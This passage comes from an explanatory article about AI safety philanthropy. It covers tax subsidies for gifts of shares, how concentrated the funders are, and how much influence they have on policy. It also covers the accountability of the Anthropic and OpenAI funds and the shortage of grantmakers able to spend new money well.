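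That subsidy can be larger for gifts of AI company shares than for cash. The donor in the earlier example saved $341,250 in income tax by giving away $1 million in cash. If the donor instead gives $1 million in shares that cost almost nothing, they also avoid up to $238,000 in capital gains tax that they would have owed on a sale. The public then gives up to about 58 cents of each dollar donated and has no say in how the donor uses it.

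The main complaint about private funders' influence on AI policy dates from October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a fellowship that placed AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said that one billionaire's fear of distant catastrophes was drawing lawmakers' attention away from present harms such as discrimination. The complaint now comes from the right as well. Olson describes a former White House official mocking the charitable beliefs of people at Anthropic.

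The objection is more serious because private funding is concentrated. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so one couple's preferences limit how more than half of the field's private money can be spent. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* adds that Coefficient Giving now recruits people to found new groups, which gives it a say in which watchdogs exist.

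Defenders of the donors can correctly reply that fellows and think tanks only advise, while elected officials decide. But a congressional aide with half an hour a year for AI will depend heavily on whoever offers a briefing. Defenders also see donors as a counterweight to the industry. That argument was convincing when the money came from Facebook and Skype, but it becomes less so as more of the money comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. The 2026 midterms also weaken it, because the safety side outspent the industry side.

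Reich's pluralism argument is a better defence, but it depends on there being many foundations with different views. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, doesn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the new era of giving. Whether that is right depends on what the new donors do. If most Anthropic employees follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations, a few people will still decide where the field's thousands of donors give.

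The objection is much weaker for some grants than for others. Anyone can check a public benchmark or a mathematical proof, and a government can ignore it. Paying for the staff who advise a lawmaker is closer to exercising power, and voters should at least be able to find out who is paying. American foundations have to publish their grants and pay out roughly 5 per cent of their assets a year. Anthropic chose a limited liability company for its fund, which gives it more flexibility but frees it from both duties. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but in October it hadn't yet named the people who would run the fund.

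The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit, so it faces closer legal supervision, and it appoints OpenAI's board. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US institute, to its own board. Christiano is a prominent voice on the dangers of AI. His appointment may make the foundation more willing to challenge the company, but one director can't remove the conflict of interest.

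### Too few people to spend the money

A well-meaning, independent donor can still waste money if it has too few people to choose grants. Hazell guessed in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full time. The six largest funders expected to give about $1.75 billion in 2026, or $29 million to $58 million per grant investigator.

Coefficient Giving's published AI safety grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. At that size, each grantmaker would handle 16 to 33 grants a year. Hazell spent about a third of the job on other work, such as advising grantees and hiring, so a grantmaker who divided their time similarly would have five to nine working days per grant. That is enough to check a group the funder already knows, but not much time to assess a new organisation with a complicated plan. Larger grants and recent hiring will have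 given grantmakers somewhat more time per grant. By one count, Coefficient Giving had about 70 staff on AI safety by the summer and the OpenAI Foundation had around two, though presumably not all of Coefficient Giving's staff investigate grants.

At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough to fund fail or wait because nobody had time to examine them. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, agreed in an older comment that the team was too small, but said that when it looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. If so, more reviewers alone wouldn't help much. But Hazell argues that good grantmakers also create projects, by recruiting founders and suggesting better plans.

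The experience of Coefficient Giving's technical team offers some support for that view. The team grew from one grant investigator to three, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The team thought each dollar was doing about as much good as before, but it was judging its own work, and most of those grants were too recent to have produced much.

The skill of funders' staff is harder to assess than their number. In 2025 the former director of the Center for AI Policy looked up the AI safety staff of five large funders and found nobody who had made grants at a foundation outside the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. None of the five seemed to score applications against written criteria, as many ordinary foundations do. The center had closed for lack of money, so its former director isn't a neutral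 source, but the facts are easy to check. Public funders do better here, judging by the Alignment Project, which states its criteria and uses outside reviewers.

A points system could lead funders to reject the unusual, ambitious projects that hits-based giving is meant to find. Funders could avoid this by letting a grantmaker overrule the score and record the reason. After three years, they could check whether those grants did better than the others.

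Money that arrives faster than grantmakers can handle it may sit in accounts. Many new donors will use donor-advised funds, which held about $326 billion in 2024 and have no legal duty to pay anything out. In a typical year, more than a third of these accounts make no grants. Donors who don't want to wait can rely on other people's judgement, as OpenAI did when it paid for projects that UK AISI's reviewers had already approved. A donor without AI shares could pay the salaries of several independent grantmakers. At $250,000 each, ten of them would cost $2.5 million a year, and at the rates above they would direct at least $290 million.
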